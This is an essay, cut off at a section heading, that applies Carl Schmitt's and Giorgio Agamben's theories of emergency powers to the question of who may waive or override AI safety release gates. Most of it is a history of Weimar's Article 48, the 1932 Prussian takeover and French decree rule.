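# Schmitt, Agamben and the power to waive AI safety gates

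## Release gates, emergency powers and the question of who may set them aside

A release gate is a review or test that an artificial intelligence (AI) model must pass before its developer releases it or puts it to a given use. The companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time, run gates on their own products, and governments have begun to add their own reviews. A gate is useful only if it can stop a model that somebody wants to release. That person may be a chief executive with a rival close behind, or a president who thinks the country needs the model for its defence, and either may decide that the situation is too unusual for the ordinary procedure.

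Lawyers and philosophers have argued for a century about decisions of that kind. The German jurist Carl Schmitt and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben wrote two of the best-known accounts. Both were writing about states, so it is not obvious how far their arguments apply to a safety test at a software company.

### From training to release

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at programming. Such a model might also be good at breaking into computers, so the company's testers put it in a sandbox, a set of machines cut off from the outside world, and give it practice networks to attack. They compare the results with a threshold the company wrote down beforehand, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a well-defended system without human help. If the model falls short of the threshold, the company releases it as usual. Otherwise, the company has to add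 safeguards, such as filters that block requests for attack code, and check that they work. Someone with authority then reviews the results and either releases the model, perhaps to a few vetted customers at first, or holds it.

Real procedures have more than one gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides risk management into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. Once its own staff start using a model, it tests alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors the model closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. Two months before, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed an even earlier gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement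 learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks.

The earlier gates matter because a company can get a lot of use out of a model it never releases, including help in building the next one. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, said on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay proactive and said that no particular safety or security risk lay behind it, so a company can evidently hold a model back even when no test result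 requires it.

Somebody also has to choose what to measure. In an essay from the same day, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI favours basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Competent engineers could disagree about whether they can, and whoever settles the disagreement has some power over the gate, even if everybody follows the rules.

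### Company policies, voluntary reviews and legal requirements

What it takes to set a gate aside depends on who stands behind it.

The procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic are company policy. A frontier safety policy says which tests and safeguards a company's most capable models need before further training or release. The company writes the policy, runs the tests, grades the results and can change the text. A chief executive who wants to bypass it needs no outside permission, though he may have to overcome resistance from his own staff, who can go to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Competition, however, puts pressure on companies to relax their safeguards. In the essay that the Free Press Journal describes,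 OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position.

In a voluntary government review, a company lets officials test a model although no law obliges it to. The main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that laboratories give it versions with reduced safety guardrails for these tests. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test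 AI models* notes that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing when it signed the new agreements, because Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would have granted it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for another voluntary review and stated that it imposed no mandatory licence.

Without breaking the law, a company can set such a review aside by declining to take part, and officials can do so by not asking for the model. It is less clear whether a company can decline without consequences. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework which followed the order is voluntary in name only. The government has shown that it can hurt a developer by other means. Tom's Hardware noted that the Pentagon designated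 Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons.

A developer who skips a review required by law, by contrast, commits an offence or at least risks a penalty, and a court can be asked to step in. The nearest American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives a company's own policy some legal force, but it does not require a permit before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California puts the Act into practice will matter well beyond the state.

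Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a federal permit by executive order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt. Amodei has asked for such a law, writing in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this idea went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing at the end of November.

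Some arrangements fall between these types. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with the White House under which they police themselves. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, a commitment that is hard to breach because it is only an aim.

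If a chief executive releases a model that a gate has stopped, the significance of his act depends on the kind of gate. If the gate was company policy, he has made a management decision, perhaps a bad one. If it was a voluntary review, he has withdrawn his cooperation and may face consequences later. It is only when a statute required the review that he needs either a power in that statute to excuse him or a willingness to break the law and see whether anyone stops him.

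### Waiver, override, emergency and exception

Everyday speech runs together several ways of escaping a rule, and the dispute over Schmitt and Agamben turns on keeping them apart.

A waiver is a decision, made under a written power, that a gate need not be passed in a given case. For example, the rules of a block of flats might require the lift to be shut down if it misses its annual inspection, but allow the building manager to keep it running for one more week if the inspector is ill. A manager who uses that clause grants a waiver.

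An override sets a gate aside without a written power to do so, or against the terms of that power. The same manager overrides the rule if he tears off the "out of order" tape in the third week because the tenants are complaining. This is an override even if the lift is perfectly safe, because nobody gave him the power to set the rule aside.

A state of emergency is a legally declared condition that gives a government extra powers, usually for a limited time. After a flood, a mayor might declare one under a statute that both grants and limits her extra powers, letting her impose a curfew for two weeks but requiring the council's consent to extend it.

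A state of exception is the suspension of the legal order itself, by a decision that existing law does not determine. The mayor would create one in her town if she announced that the ordinary laws no longer applied, sent the council and the judges home, and ruled by order until she judged the danger to be over. The police would also have to go along with her for there to be a state of exception.

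On these definitions, a company that drops its own safety policy does not create a state of exception, because the law still applies as before. Schmitt's vocabulary fits that case by analogy at best, and it fits better the closer a gate comes to being law. The people in charge can also get round a gate without a waiver or an override, by rewriting the threshold before the test or reading a borderline result generously. These methods are less dramatic and harder to see from outside.

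### Schmitt, Agamben and the two questions

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that the sovereign is whoever decides on the state of exception, and that no law written in advance can guide the decision (*Carl Schmitt*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 (*Carl Schmitt*, Kris Yotam wiki) and later defended Hitler's killing of political opponents.

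Giorgio Agamben adopted Schmitt's concept in *State of Exception* (English translation, 2005) and argued that governments now use such suspensions as a normal way of ruling. One of his main examples is how the United States treated prisoners it captured in the "war on terror".

Schmitt's and Agamben's work raises two questions about AI: whether the people who control frontier AI or state security would override a safety review that stood in their way, and who exactly would do so.

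The first question is about predicting behaviour, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as an "override". In a clear case, the gate's result is against release, someone wants to release anyway, and the release goes ahead although no written power covers it. If the same person had used a waiver clause, the outcome for the public might be identical, but the case would be evidence against the idea that rules stop counting when the stakes are high, because he would have taken the trouble to find a rule. Some releases that look like defiance may have been permitted by a clause that few people had read.

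On Schmitt's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it, the sovereign is whoever can in fact take the decision and make it hold, even if the law does not recognise them. A list of job titles therefore cannot show who has the power to set a release gate aside. For a frontier model, the candidates include a chief executive, a board, a president and a security agency, and it need not be the same one each time. The power to release a model over an objection may also sit with different people from the power to stop one that has passed its gates. The US government used the second power in 2026 when it ordered the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, under criteria that the public has never seen, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

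### What different kinds of evidence can show

Written rules are the easiest evidence to check. Statutes, executive orders and company policies show who, if anyone, may grant a waiver, on what grounds and for how long. They cannot show whether anyone will obey them under pressure, but without them it would be impossible to tell an override from a waiver.

The conduct of AI companies bears more directly on the first question, because their gates have already delayed releases and cost them money. But the public record is selective, because companies publish their pauses, which reflect well on them, and have good reason to keep quiet about a test result that somebody explained away. Announced delays are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than they look, although a delay that visibly costs a company money is still some evidence.

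The US government's actions in 2026 bear particularly on the second question, since they show officials dealing with frontier models when there was little law on the subject. This evidence covers one government over one year, and much of what happened was not public. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered.

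Data on past emergencies show how often governments in many countries declared an emergency over many years, and what they did with the powers. The AI record has no comparable numbers, so these data are the best available test of Agamben's claim that the exception has become normal. But they cover governments responding to wars, disasters and similar events. The chief executive of an AI company has a product to sell, no police force, and rivals who may release first, so government behavior is only a rough guide to what he would do.

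## Schmitt's argument that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception

Schmitt developed his theory as a young professor in the Weimar Republic, Germany's parliamentary democracy after the First World War, and set out most of it in four books. *Dictatorship* (1921) is a history of emergency rule, and *Political Theology* (1922) contains his definition of sovereignty. *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931) and *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), written as the republic was failing, discuss what its president ought to do.

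### What "decides on the exception" means

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt argues that disputes about sovereignty are over who decides, in an actual conflict, what the public interest requires or whether public order is in danger. Earlier jurists usually defined sovereignty as the highest power in a state, one that derives from no other, but Schmitt objects that nobody disputes this definition. Who decides matters because every party in a divided country claims to want the general good, and an army bureaucracy, a town council run by merchants and a radical party would see "disorder" in quite different things.

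Schmitt therefore opens the book with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." In his foreword to the English edition, the political theorist Tracy Strong notes that "decides on" could mean deciding whether there is an exception or deciding what to do about it. He argues that Schmitt meant both. Someone who could declare an exception but then had to hand over to someone else would not be sovereign, nor would a general who could do whatever he liked once parliament had declared an exception but could not declare one himself.

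Schmitt sets the bar for an exception high. An ordinary police measure or emergency decree need not reach it, since an exception requires authority without limits in principle. Even then the result is not anarchy, because the state remains and keeps some kind of order while the law recedes. The sovereign, on this account, stands outside the normal legal system and yet belongs to it, since it is he who decides whether to suspend the constitution. (Agamben later built much of his own theory on that double position.)

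Schmitt cites the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin as a historical authority. Bodin held that a prince must keep his promises to the estates, the assemblies that represented the ranks of society, except under urgent necessity. He argued that if the prince had to consult a senate first, his subjects could dispense with him, and rule would pass back and forth between prince and subjects, which Bodin thought absurd. Many constitutions now work in roughly that way, with a president who may act first and a parliament or court that may undo what he did. Schmitt recognised this, writing that modern constitutional development tends towards eliminating the sovereign in his sense. He thought that whether anyone could ever banish the extreme exception from the world was a matter of philosophical conviction rather than a question for lawyers.

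### The argument step by step

Schmitt does not number his steps, and he does not take them in order, but the first chapter contains roughly this argument.

1. Legal norms presuppose a normal situation. A law that obliges tenants to pay rent by bank transfer assumes that the banks are open. Schmitt's own phrase is that a norm needs a "homogeneous medium", and that no norm applies to chaos. This is mostly a conceptual point about what it takes to apply a rule. How much disorder a legal system can stand before its rules stop working is an empirical question, and Schmitt offers no evidence on it.

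2. No norm can list every emergency in advance. An emergency statute might name floods, epidemics and invasions, and the next crisis may be none of these. This is an empirical claim about human foresight, and it is hard to dispute. But a legislature that cannot list every emergency can still write a general phrase, such as "serious danger to public security", and attach a procedure to it.

3. Someone must judge that the situation is no longer normal. This step is conceptual, because a rule cannot apply itself. The "someone" could be a committee, though, or two bodies that have to agree, and nothing so far requires the judgement to be final.

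4. That judgement cannot be derived from the norm. This too is a conceptual claim, and most of the argument depends on how strongly one takes it.

5. Whoever makes the judgement effectively is sovereign. As a definition this is conceptual, and Schmitt may define his terms as he likes. Whether a given country contains anyone who fits the definition is an empirical matter.

Schmitt gives a weaker and a stronger version of the fourth step. At first he says only that one cannot *entirely* derive the decision from the norm. That is true of much everyday law. A judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care cannot read the answer off the statute, but she has the statute to guide her, and a higher court can correct her. A few pages later Schmitt writes that in the exception the decision frees itself from all normative ties and becomes absolute. He needs this stronger version, because only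 a decision without legal guidance would put the person who makes it above the law. But his argument that no one can foresee every emergency supports only the weaker version.

Schmitt considers the obvious solution of giving somebody emergency powers and restricting them with time limits, lists of permitted measures and mutual control. He says these restrictions make the question of sovereignty less important but do not eliminate it. Presumably he means that in an extreme case somebody would still have to decide whether to respect the time limit. That may be so, but a country where the question rarely matters is different from one where it matters every week, and Schmitt's definition does not measure that difference.

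The last step also has a problem. Lars Vinx, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Schmitt in 2025, observes that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the whole of the law and make the suspension effective. These countries may be badly prepared for a catastrophe, but it would be odd to say that they have no legal order. Vinx concludes that Schmitt must mean that a legal system is no longer legitimate once no sovereign guarantees normal conditions, since he cannot plausibly mean that the system no longer exists.

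That claim is much more contentious, and Schmitt defended it with the theory in *The Concept of the Political* (1927). He argued that a political community exists where people distinguish friends from enemies and are willing to fight and die over the distinction. In a bitterly divided society, the groups will not agree on what counts as normal, so a sovereign who restores "normality" has to impose one group's idea of it on the others, by force if necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he also needs enough powerful people on his side to succeed, so he cannot just invent an emergency that nobody else believes in.

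The general doctrine behind Schmitt's argument is decisionism, which holds that a legal order ultimately rests on a decision rather than a norm. Strong warns against taking this to mean that any choice is better than none, since Schmitt asked for a "genuine" decision. Schmitt himself soon had reservations. In a new preface of November 1933, he added a third way of thinking about law, which starts from established institutions, and conceded that by focusing on the moment, a decisionist always risks missing what is stable in a political movement.

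### Two kinds of dictatorship

Schmitt's 1921 book *Dictatorship* begins with ancient Rome. The republic could appoint a dictator for a limited time and let him use extra-legal force to defend it. He had enormous power but was not sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because others had appointed him and set his term. Schmitt calls this a commissarial dictatorship, which suspends a constitution in order to preserve it. One of his modern examples is Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War. The absolute monarchs of early modern Europe also used commissars who ruled by dictatorial methods, but these commissars were only agents, and the monarch kept the decision on the exception.

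The French Revolution produced a new form of rule, which Schmitt calls sovereign dictatorship. The revolutionary governments had no constitution to defend, since the old one was gone and the new one was not yet in force. They ruled the French people by dictatorial methods, while claiming to act in the people's name, to create conditions in which a new constitution could take effect. Schmitt considered sovereign dictatorship a democratic institution because it appeals to the people's power to give itself a constitution. But the people cannot formally confer that authority on the dictator, because he has set every procedure aside. They can at most go along with his claim to speak for them.

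The two dictatorships differ in the dictator's aim and the source of his authority. Both kinds may censor newspapers and lock people up, so at first it can be hard to tell which kind one is living under. The most useful sign is probably whether somebody other than the dictator can end his powers. If nobody can, a dictator who says he is only protecting the constitution may keep those powers indefinitely.

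Commentators disagree about how the book relates to *Political Theology*, published a year later. Strong cites the political theorist John McCormick, who thinks the later work repudiates much of what was valuable in the earlier one. Strong disagrees, and reads *Political Theology* as an account of what underlies both kinds of dictatorship and makes them possible.

### Article 48

The Weimar constitution had an emergency clause, Article 48, which Vinx describes in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, a volume of translated documents named after Schmitt's book. The president could compel a German state to carry out its duties towards the Reich (the national level of government), by armed force if necessary. He could also take whatever measures were necessary to restore order after a severe threat to public security. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, at once, and suspend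 the measures if it asked him to. As written, the clause provided for a state of emergency and not a state of exception, because it also provided a way to end the powers it granted.

Schmitt already thought in 1922 that the clause was lopsided, because its rules about who could invoke it, and under whose control, were in the liberal tradition, but the powers themselves had no limit. A president who used them without a check, he wrote, would be in the position of the French king whom an article of the royal charter had made sovereign. In later work he interpreted the clause more and more broadly, arguing that the president could interfere with any constitutional right for the sake of public security. The president could still only suspend the constitution, not abolish it, so his dictatorship remained commissarial.

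Article 48 let the Reichstag cancel the president's emergency decrees, but this check depended on a Reichstag that could act, and after 1930 there was no majority for any government. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to May 1932, governed through these decrees. The democratic parties would not legislate for him, but they also declined to vote him out, because that would have forced new elections, so parliament mostly let the decrees stand. President Paul von Hindenburg then dismissed Brüning and appointed Franz von Papen, an ultra-conservative, whose government dissolved the Reichstag. By the summer of 1932, a clause meant for emergencies had been the ordinary means of governing Germany for about two years, though nobody had announced a suspension of the constitution.

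The crisis made it urgent to settle who should protect the constitution from its enemies. In *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Schmitt argued that this should be the president rather than a constitutional court. He thought a court would be of little use in a crisis if it ruled only where the law gave a clear answer. If it took on disputed cases, a few judges would be deciding the political identity of the people, which he thought they had no authority to do.

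*Legality and Legitimacy* dealt with parties that wanted to destroy the republic by lawful means. According to George Schwab, Schmitt's translator, Schmitt saw a danger that a hostile party with an ordinary majority could pass any ordinary law. With a larger majority it could, according to the leading commentators, rewrite the constitution. Once in power, it could legally keep its rivals from gaining power. Schmitt answered that only parties committed to the constitution should have an equal chance to compete, and that Hindenburg should use his full powers to save the state. He meant this partly as a barrier against the Nazis. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also considering the idea that the president might go well beyond Article 48 and make the republic more authoritarian.

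### The takeover of Prussia in July 1932

The social democrat Otto Braun led the government of Prussia, the largest German state. His coalition lost its majority in the state election of April 1932. The Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats and the communists won 57. Together they could block any other party's candidate, but the communists would support neither a Nazi nor a social democratic prime minister. Twelve days before the election, the old majority had changed the parliamentary rules to require an absolute majority of the votes for a new prime minister. No candidate could get one, so Braun stayed on as caretaker.

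Papen wanted Prussia's executive power, including its police, for himself. He was also courting the Nazis, who expected large gains in the coming national election, and taking the police away from the social democrats would please them. In June his government had lifted Brüning's ban on the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force. Street fighting followed. The worst of it was in the town of Altona, where Nazis, communists and police clashed in July. Vinx considers Papen's government as responsible as Prussia's for the breakdown of order.

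On 20 July, Hindenburg appointed the chancellor, Papen, commissioner for Prussia in the *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932). The ordinance authorised Papen to remove the Prussian ministers, take over the prime minister's work and put other commissioners in charge of the ministries. Both men signed it, and it had no end date. Hindenburg cited the part of Article 48 on states that neglect their duties, which implied that Prussia had neglected some, but he did not say which. Papen removed every minister the same day.

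Braun's government took its case to the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal in Leipzig for disputes between the Reich and the states, rather than resist by force. Several other states joined the case because they feared they would be next. Parliamentary parties also took part, and the jurist Hermann Heller represented the Prussian parliament's Social Democrats. Schmitt was one of the Reich's lawyers.

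In his closing speech, *Prussia contra Reich* (1932), which survives in translation, Schmitt begins by asking who is entitled to speak for Prussia. He argues that if the president had appointed the commissioners lawfully, they were the government of Prussia. The former ministers were then in court only by a legal fiction, and could not appeal to the independence of a state they no longer governed. He compares the case to removing a fox that somebody had made guardian of the henhouse, and says one could raise all kinds of objections to this, but surely not the independence of the garden.

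Schmitt then claimed that Hindenburg might have to step in to protect a state's independence, since a centralised party could put its own agents into that state's government. Heller called out that this was outrageous. Schmitt insisted that he was speaking in the abstract, but everyone in the room knew that Braun was a Social Democrat.

Schmitt agreed that the tribunal was a guardian of the constitution, but only in the way that a court can be one. A constitution also needed political decisions, and these belonged to the president, at his discretion and "within certain boundaries". This is a more modest case than *Political Theology* would have allowed him to make. Schmitt argued that the constitution authorised Hindenburg's decision, not that the decision was valid because Hindenburg had the power to enforce it. Any competent advocate would have argued the same, but it shows that even Schmitt,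 with the president behind him, thought he needed a constitutional clause to support the decision.

On 25 October the court rejected the charge that Prussia had broken its duties and held that the Reich could not permanently depose the ministers or take over all their powers. But it found the Reich's control of the Prussian administration temporarily justified to protect public security. According to JTA's *Expect Reinstatement of Dr. Badt, Ministerial Director and Member of Federal Council*, an agency report from the time, the Reich could bar the ministers from administrative acts but had to leave them the right to represent Prussia in the Federal Council.

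Some people took this as a defeat for Papen. The Spectator's *German Election Prospects* (1932) remarked that the verdict showed even Article 48 had its limits. The Waikato Times' *Upheld by the Court* (1932) reported that Braun's cabinet met the next day and decided its duty was to work within the ruling. But Braun had mainly won the right to speak for Prussia, and Papen kept control of the police.

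Three months later Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, and Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propagandist, joked that Papen had removed the republicans and democrats so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do. The tribunal in Leipzig stopped work in February 1933. At the end of March Hitler's government passed a law that dissolved the other state parliaments and reallocated their seats according to that month's national election results.

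This gives Schmitt's theory some support. The men who controlled the administration in July still controlled it in October, even after the court ruled that much of what they had done was unlawful. The court also had an awkward reason to be cautious, because Hindenburg was constitutionally responsible for carrying out its judgments.

Other parts of the story fit the theory badly. Hindenburg stretched a written power rather than suspending the legal order, and a court ruled that he had stretched it too far. Papen's success also depended on Braun's decision not to resist, and nobody can know what would have happened if the Prussian police had been ordered to fight. Most awkwardly for Schmitt, Papen's government had helped to cause the disorder that it then cited as its reason for acting. If the sovereign decides what counts as an exception, as Schmitt held, nobody has grounds to call that emergency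 a pretext, whereas a court that asked for evidence could have called it one.

### Kelsen's reply

Schmitt's main opponent in these debates was Hans Kelsen, who had helped draft the Austrian constitution of 1920 and sat on Austria's constitutional court until 1929. Kelsen thought that the power to decide itself comes from law.

Kelsen argued from what he called the hierarchy of norms. A judge's ruling is binding because a statute authorises it, and the statute is binding because parliament passed it as the constitution requires. The person who makes the new norm at each level has some freedom, which tends to be greater at higher levels, so a parliament has far more than a traffic court. But Kelsen thought this was only a difference of degree, because a legislator who passes a statute is also applying law, namely the constitution. A president who issues a decree under Article 48 is likewise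 applying law, since that article gives him his wide discretion.

If that is right, a court can check the president's decree for the same reason it can check a local official's permit. Kelsen (1929), in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, describes constitutional review as one of several technical devices for keeping state action legal. Without it, he believed, the constitution would be second-rate law, since nobody could enforce it against those it was meant to bind. He thought a federation especially needed such a court, to arbitrate impartially when the centre and a state both claimed the same power. Prussia's case three years later was such a conflict.

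The ruling therefore disappointed him. He thought the judges had treated the decree as unconstitutional but failed to annul its effects, out of too much deference to the president. A proper constitutional court might have avoided this. New Rambler Review's *Guarding the Guardians* notes that the ruling did not please Schmitt either. He had the opposite objection, that the court should not have reviewed the substance of the president's decision at all.

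As early as 1922, Schmitt wrote that Kelsen had solved the problem of sovereignty by negating it. If every norm gets its force from another norm, one eventually arrives at the constitution and has to explain why anybody obeys it. Kelsen kept such questions out of legal science and left them to sociologists. Schmitt thought, with some justification, that Kelsen's system was tidy only because it ignored its hardest question.

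The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an objection to Schmitt's view of emergencies based on norms of competence, which are rules that determine who may decide a matter but not how they should decide it. A legal system can assign every disputed question to some court or official. Their final decisions will sometimes be wrong and still binding, but that does not make them a sovereign above the law. Schmitt's implied answer is that norms of competence also presuppose a normal situation, because in a real collapse the police may no longer obey whoever the constitution names.

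That answer shows that law depends on obedience, and Kelsen could have agreed. But the sovereign also depends on obedience, because his decision is effective only if soldiers and civil servants carry it out. They are likely to ask whether he is entitled to give the order. In July 1932 it mattered to both sides that Papen had a signed decree.

### Heller's reply

Heller, a social democrat, took a position between Schmitt and Kelsen. He agreed with Schmitt that Kelsen had been wrong to try to get rid of sovereignty, because law needs somebody to decide. But in his 1927 book on sovereignty he argued that decisions and norms depend on each other. One man's will can move a whole state only because an organisation carries it out, and rules hold that organisation together. In a democracy, he held, the sovereign was the people, acting through the institutions that those rules set up. The president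 was one of those institutions, and his emergency powers did not make him sovereign.

In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt argued that a people must already exist as a political unity before it can give itself a constitution, so constitutional rules cannot be what makes it able to act. But without rules about voting or representation, the only guide to what a people wants is whoever claims to speak for it, and several people may claim to at once. Heller's account seems more realistic on this point, though it is less helpful in the rare case where the institutions really have collapsed.

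Jurists such as Adrian Vermeule and David Dyzenhaus have continued the Weimar-era argument about whether law can govern emergencies.

### The defence of Hitler's killings

At the end of June 1934, Hitler had leaders of the SA and other opponents murdered without trial. Schmitt, by then one of the most influential lawyers in the new regime, defended the killings in an article called "The Führer Protects the Law". He wrote that a true leader is always also a judge, and that Hitler's act had itself been justice of the highest kind.

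Scholars have argued ever since about whether this follows from the theory. Joseph Bendersky and Schwab see an ambitious man who adapted to whoever was in charge. They can point out that Schmitt warned against a legal Nazi takeover as late as 1932, and that professional rivals pushed him out of his positions in 1936 as a turncoat who had converted to further his career. The second edition of *Political Theology* also fits this picture. Schmitt said he had cut only inessential passages, but Schwab noticed that the cuts included Schmitt's favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a former friend who was Jewish.

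Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman find more continuity. In the 1920s Schmitt had already argued that a political community has to identify its internal enemies, and that a sovereign dictator may suppress them to create the unity on which law depends. After 1933 he described the Nazi seizure of power as a genuine revolution in which the German people gave themselves a new constitution. By that account, Hitler's rule looks perfectly legitimate by the standards of Schmitt's earlier work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is no need to assume a radical break.

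Schmitt's theory did not oblige him to support Hitler, since one can believe that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception and still think that a particular sovereign is a murderer. But someone who accepts the whole theory has given up the best legal objection to the murders, that no emergency entitles a government to kill people without trial. Schmitt's 1934 article also goes further than *Political Theology* (1922), in which the law recedes during an exception and the state acts without it. In the article, he claimed that the killings *were* law. The 1922 definition can still be used to ask who is able to set the rules aside in a crisis, without approving of whoever has that power.

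## Agamben's argument that the exception becomes the normal condition

In Schmitt's exception, the sovereign suspends the law temporarily so that normal conditions, and with them the law, can return. Giorgio Agamben thinks they never fully return in modern states, because governments now habitually rule by measures they once kept for wars and uprisings.

*Homo Sacer* (Agamben, 1998; first published in Italian in 1995) takes its title from a figure in archaic Roman law, a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder. Agamben uses "bare life" for a human being who has lost all legal and political standing, and claims that producing such life is the basic activity of sovereign power. *State of Exception* (Agamben, 2005; first published in Italian in 2003) adds a history of emergency rule from the French Revolution to the American prison at Guantánamo Bay.

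### Benjamin's eighth thesis

The idea comes from Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic who wrote his theses on the philosophy of history in 1940, months before he died while fleeing the Nazis. In the eighth, he argued that the experience of oppressed people shows that the present state of exception is "not the exception but the rule". He wanted historians to adopt a view of history that fits this, and opponents of fascism to bring about a *real* state of exception. He was criticizing people who were amazed that fascism was still possible in the twentieth century. He described history as oppressed people experience it and offered no evidence about constitutions or decrees.

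Agamben turned Benjamin's remark into a claim about public law. In a passage of *Homo Sacer* that Watkin prints beside Benjamin's, he wrote that "the exception everywhere becomes the rule" while bare life moves from the margins of politics to its centre. An essay on the Telos Press blog objects that writers in this tradition cite the eighth thesis to support a view of sovereignty that Schmitt's own work would contradict. The objection is fair but limited. A sentence from 1940 cannot establish what governments did before or since, so Agamben has to establish that through his history.

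He also reads the thesis as the last move in a long argument between Benjamin and Schmitt. In "Critique of Violence" (1921), Benjamin distinguished violence that makes law, such as a conquest, from violence that preserves it, such as policing. He asked whether there could be a "pure" violence that does neither and breaks the cycle. In *The state of emergency*, a 2002 lecture in Paris, Agamben suggests that Schmitt wrote *Political Theology* (1922) in reply. If the sovereign can declare an exception, even violence outside the law stays connected to the legal order, so Benjamin's pure violence cannot exist.

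Scholars usually say that Schmitt influenced Benjamin, since Benjamin read him in 1923 and cited him in his book on German tragic drama. Agamben argues that Benjamin influenced Schmitt. This is possible, because Schmitt wrote for the journal that had published Benjamin's essay, but the evidence is circumstantial. Little in Agamben's account of modern government depends on this claim.

### From the state of siege to government by decree

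The state of exception began as a military institution. A French decree of 1791 dealt with the state of siege, in which the military commander of a threatened town took over the powers of its civilian authorities. A law of 1797 and a Napoleonic decree of 1811 loosened the link to actual sieges. French jurists came to speak of a "fictitious" or "political" state of siege, which a government could declare against rioters even when no foreign army was near. Agamben stresses that democratic revolutionaries, not absolute kings, invented this device.

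The First World War made the exception general. On 2 August 1914 President Poincaré put the whole of France under a state of siege. Parliament confirmed his decree two days later, and the siege lasted until October 1919, eleven months after the fighting stopped. Parliament met again from January 1915, but many of the laws it passed handed its powers to ministers. A law of February 1918 let the government regulate the production and sale of food by decree, with almost no restriction.

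After the war, governments used the same method for financial policy. In 1924, with the franc in danger, Poincaré, by then prime minister, asked for full powers over finance, and parliament granted them for four months. In 1935 Pierre Laval's government issued more than five hundred decrees with the force of law to avoid a devaluation. The left, led by Léon Blum, attacked the practice as fascist. Two years later Blum was in power himself and asked for full powers in order to devalue. He did not get them, but his successor did. This is the most persuasive episode in Agamben's history, because nobody in it set out to abolish parliamentary government, and even a critic of full powers asked for them once he was in office.

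In Germany, governments used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution more than 250 times. The article called for a law to set out the conditions and limits of the president's emergency powers, but the Reichstag never passed one. On 28 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, a decree suspended the constitution's guarantees of individual liberty, and nobody ever revoked it. Agamben concludes that, legally, the entire Third Reich was a twelve-year state of exception.

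In the last stage, governments no longer declare a state of exception. No French president has used Article 16, the emergency clause in the present constitution, since de Gaulle invoked it in 1961 during the Algerian crisis. Agamben argues that this is because "security" has replaced the declared exception as a normal technique of government, so ministers can now use routine decrees, which parliament ratifies afterwards, to do what once required a declaration.

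France later provided a better example than any in the book. It declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Before ending it two years later, France wrote modified versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Once a power becomes part of ordinary law, it has no expiry date and no longer looks exceptional to the officials who use it.

Most of the French episodes between the wars were states of emergency, though, rather than states of exception. Parliament voted the powers, and in 1924 it attached a time limit. Agamben would answer that he is interested in the habit these votes created. But he also makes a much stronger claim, that constitutional dictatorship leads "inevitably" to a totalitarian regime, and one of his own cases contradicts it. In August 1914 the Swiss parliament gave its government unlimited power to protect the country's security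 and neutrality, in vaguer terms than most of the warring states had used, yet Switzerland did not become totalitarian.

### "Force of law" and the Roman iustitium

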